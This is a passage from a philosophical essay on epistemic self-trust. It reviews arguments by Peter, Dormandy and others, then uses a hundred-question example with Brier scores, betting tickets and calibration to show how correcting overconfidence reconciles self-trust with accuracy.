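Everyone has to use their own faculties to judge anything, including whether other people are reliable. Some philosophers infer that a person may trust herself more than she trusts others, unless she has a special reason not to. Peter (2019), in *Epistemic Self-Trust and Doxastic Disagreements*, thinks this confuses how people form beliefs with how much weight those beliefs deserve. Like Fricker, she grants that people may use their faculties because they can't avoid it. But that permission is no reason to believe that their faculties are reliable, much less better than anyone else's.

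Peter discusses an example from Karl Schafer in which you have a list of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, each 95 percent likely to be correct. Someone gives you a second list, which agrees with the first on 95 questions. Schafer concludes that, without other evidence, you should consider the second list less reliable than the first. Peter replies that the second list might be perfect, and the five disagreements might be errors in the first list.

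Peter's case is even stronger than she claims. A perfect list should agree with yours on about 95 questions, and the second list did. If the second list were only as good as yours, and its mistakes were independent of yours, the two should agree on about 90 or 91. So 95 agreements are some evidence that the second list is better than yours. Schafer would be right if somebody had carelessly copied the second list from the first, but that would be a special reason to distrust it.

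Peter agrees with Pasnau that something other than evidence can justify self-trust. She thinks trusting yourself means relying on your faculties with a positive attitude, which needn't include believing that they are reliable. People have to settle on beliefs to act, so they can have practical reasons to trust themselves when they have no evidence either way about their reliability. But she thinks these reasons lose their force once there is evidence that they have trusted themselves too much. For example, if you rank a job applicant last and a colleague you consider just as good a judge ranks the same applicant first, at least one of you has made a mistake, and you should reconsider.

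For Peter, practical reasons count only where the evidence leaves room for them, so she doesn't weigh trust against accuracy. She argues that self-trust is reliance on one's faculties *to get the truth*, so a person who holds on to a belief against the evidence has lost sight of what she was trusting them for. That seems right about faculties, but Pasnau can answer that he values agreement between a person's beliefs and how things look to her, which she can have whether or not it leads to the truth.

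### Trusting yourself to do the work

Dormandy (2020) argues that trusting yourself brings better epistemic results than merely relying on yourself. She thinks people can rely on their faculties but can't trust them, because a faculty can't care about anyone. But a person also relies on *herself* to decide what to read, whether to get glasses, which evidence to take seriously and whether a question needs more thought. In Dormandy's view, a person trusts herself if she expects to do these things because she cares about her own need for knowledge, and holds herself to doing them well. She can then let herself down by making a sloppy mistake.

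A child who does the minimum of homework to stay out of trouble relies on himself without trusting himself. Dormandy gives three reasons why he will probably learn less than a child who does:

- Someone who cares about knowing the answer, and feels answerable for getting it, tries harder.
- Treating yourself as trustworthy encourages you to see yourself that way and to act accordingly.
- A conspicuous lack of trust suggests distrust, which may discourage you from trying.

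She also thinks self-trust helps people get the recognition they deserve for what they know. Someone who trusts herself is more likely to speak up in a meeting and keep talking when others interrupt her.

The first reason is strong, but partly by definition, since Dormandy counts care and commitment as part of a relationship of trust with oneself. The other two apply to a single person what psychologists have found about how self-image affects behaviour. That is plausible, but it doesn't measure whether self-trusting people end up with more accurate beliefs. Caring about an answer can also make someone worse at finding it, if she mainly cares about having been right.

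Dormandy, in *Intellectual Humility and Epistemic Trust*, says that trust is effective at securing knowledge when directed towards a trustworthy person. That condition matters because a bookkeeper who trusts herself may check her columns more carefully but still habitually misread 7s. Tanesini similarly counts only one kind of self-trust, which she calls confident optimism, as epistemically beneficial, and treats the arrogant, timid and servile kinds as pathological. Pasnau would have to find some good even in arrogant self-trust, though he can add that other considerations easily outweigh it.

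If Dormandy is right, self-trust is valuable mainly as a means to knowledge and recognition. Someone who wants accurate opinions then has a reason to develop self-trust, and a reason to stop if it makes her less accurate. Checking her own thinking doesn't betray this kind of trust, because careful checking is part of what she trusts herself to do.

### A hundred questions

Suppose an agent faces 100 yes-or-no questions and starts with credence 0.5 in each answer. It can leave them alone. Its average Brier penalty will then be 0.25, and it will know exactly what its later opinions are going to be. Or it can think about each question, pick an answer, and give that answer credence 0.9 and the other 0.1. It knows that it will pick correctly 80 percent of the time. Its average penalty will be

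0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

So thinking makes the agent more accurate by this measure. But suppose that after it has thought, someone offers it a ticket on each of its 100 answers. Each ticket costs 85 cents and pays $1 if the answer is right. The agent is 90 percent confident in each answer, so it buys all 100 tickets for $85. Only 80 of them pay, and it loses $5. If it had stayed at 50 percent, it would have refused every ticket and lost nothing.

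The agent can foresee all of this before it starts. Conditional on ending up 90 percent confident of an answer, it should now be 80 percent confident of that answer. It therefore has good reason not to trust its later conclusions when making decisions about these tickets. Yet it expects those conclusions to have a better Brier score than its present ones, so accuracy and trust seem to conflict here.

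The agent can remove the conflict by reporting 0.8 and 0.2 instead. Its average penalty drops to

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16,

and it now refuses the 85-cent tickets. It would still buy at 75 cents, and it should, because it would make $5 on the hundred.

The formula for immodesty shows where the improvement comes from. With p = 0.8 and x = 0.9, the penalty of 0.17 is the sum of p(1 − p), which is 0.16, and (x − p)², which is 0.01. The 0.16 arises because the agent doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong. The 0.01 comes from its overconfidence, which also loses it money on the tickets.

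The Brier score penalizes overconfidence lightly here. If the agent became certain of every answer it picked, its penalty would still be only 0.20, which is better than staying at 0.5. Yet it would be willing to pay 99 cents for each ticket, and would lose $19 on the hundred tickets. Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false. So the original conflict was between trust and a single measure of accuracy, whereas Total Trust takes every proper scoring rule into account.

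### What correction can't remove

After an agent corrects its average confidence, it may still be too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. Suppose it gets about 95 percent of the 50 easy questions and 65 percent of the 50 hard ones right. If it reports 0.8 throughout, it is calibrated overall, but someone who can tell which questions are hard could sell it 75-cent tickets on those and make $5. If the agent can tell them apart too, it should report 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.65 on the hard ones. Its average penalty then falls from 0.16 to about 0.14, and the seller loses his advantage.

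This works in general if the agent can correct itself. Suppose its current credence in some claim, conditional on ending with credence r, should be n. If it arranges to report n instead of r in those cases, it expects its Brier penalty there to fall by (r − n)². So every such failure of trust it can foresee is also a loss of accuracy it can foresee, and the same correction fixes both.

An agent that doesn't know its exact error rate still faces no conflict between trust and accuracy, because it can report its best estimate. If that estimate is wrong and the agent loses money, the loss comes from ignorance, and the agent knows of no more accurate credence to switch to.

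A conflict remains if the later agent won't accept the correction. It may always feel 90 percent sure after thinking and ignore its earlier advice. The earlier agent then has to weigh the benefit of opinions that are better on average against the risk that they will lead it to overpay. It should consider which decisions it is likely to face. If someone will be selling tickets on its answers at 60 cents, thinking makes $20 per hundred tickets, but at 85 cents it loses $5. The agent might also ask a friend to stop it from paying more than 80 cents. It doesn't have to assign a separate value to trusting itself in either case.

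Pasnau's conflict remains even when Mike knows the impartial credence and could adopt it. He objects that this credence would no longer express how the question looks to *him*, and showing him his past errors wouldn't resolve that objection. Whether the objection should count in deciding what to believe is a question about values, which scoring rules can't settle. But he could satisfy much of it by keeping his arguments and stating them frankly, while giving up any confidence he thinks the evidence doesn't support.

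### An agent that only wanted to trust itself

An agent that cared nothing for accuracy and wanted only to be able to trust its later opinions could leave all 100 questions at 0.5 forever. Its later credences would be the same as its current ones, so it would satisfy Reflection perfectly and have no changes of mind for a bookmaker to exploit.

An agent that gives up only a little of this stability can gain only a little accuracy, because thinking improves accuracy only by moving the agent's credences. The corrected agent moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 on each question. The square of that movement is 0.09, and its penalty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The two are equal whenever an agent's later credences satisfy Reflection. If the agent measures trust by how little its opinions move, every gain in accuracy from thinking counts as an equal loss of trust.

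Staying at 0.5 does no harm, but the agent could meet its goal just as well by tossing a coin for each answer, giving the result credence 0.9, and never considering the question again. It would foresee its later opinions perfectly and expect a penalty of 0.09, but its actual penalty would average 0.41. If it bought 100 of the 85-cent tickets, it would pay $85 and get back about $50.
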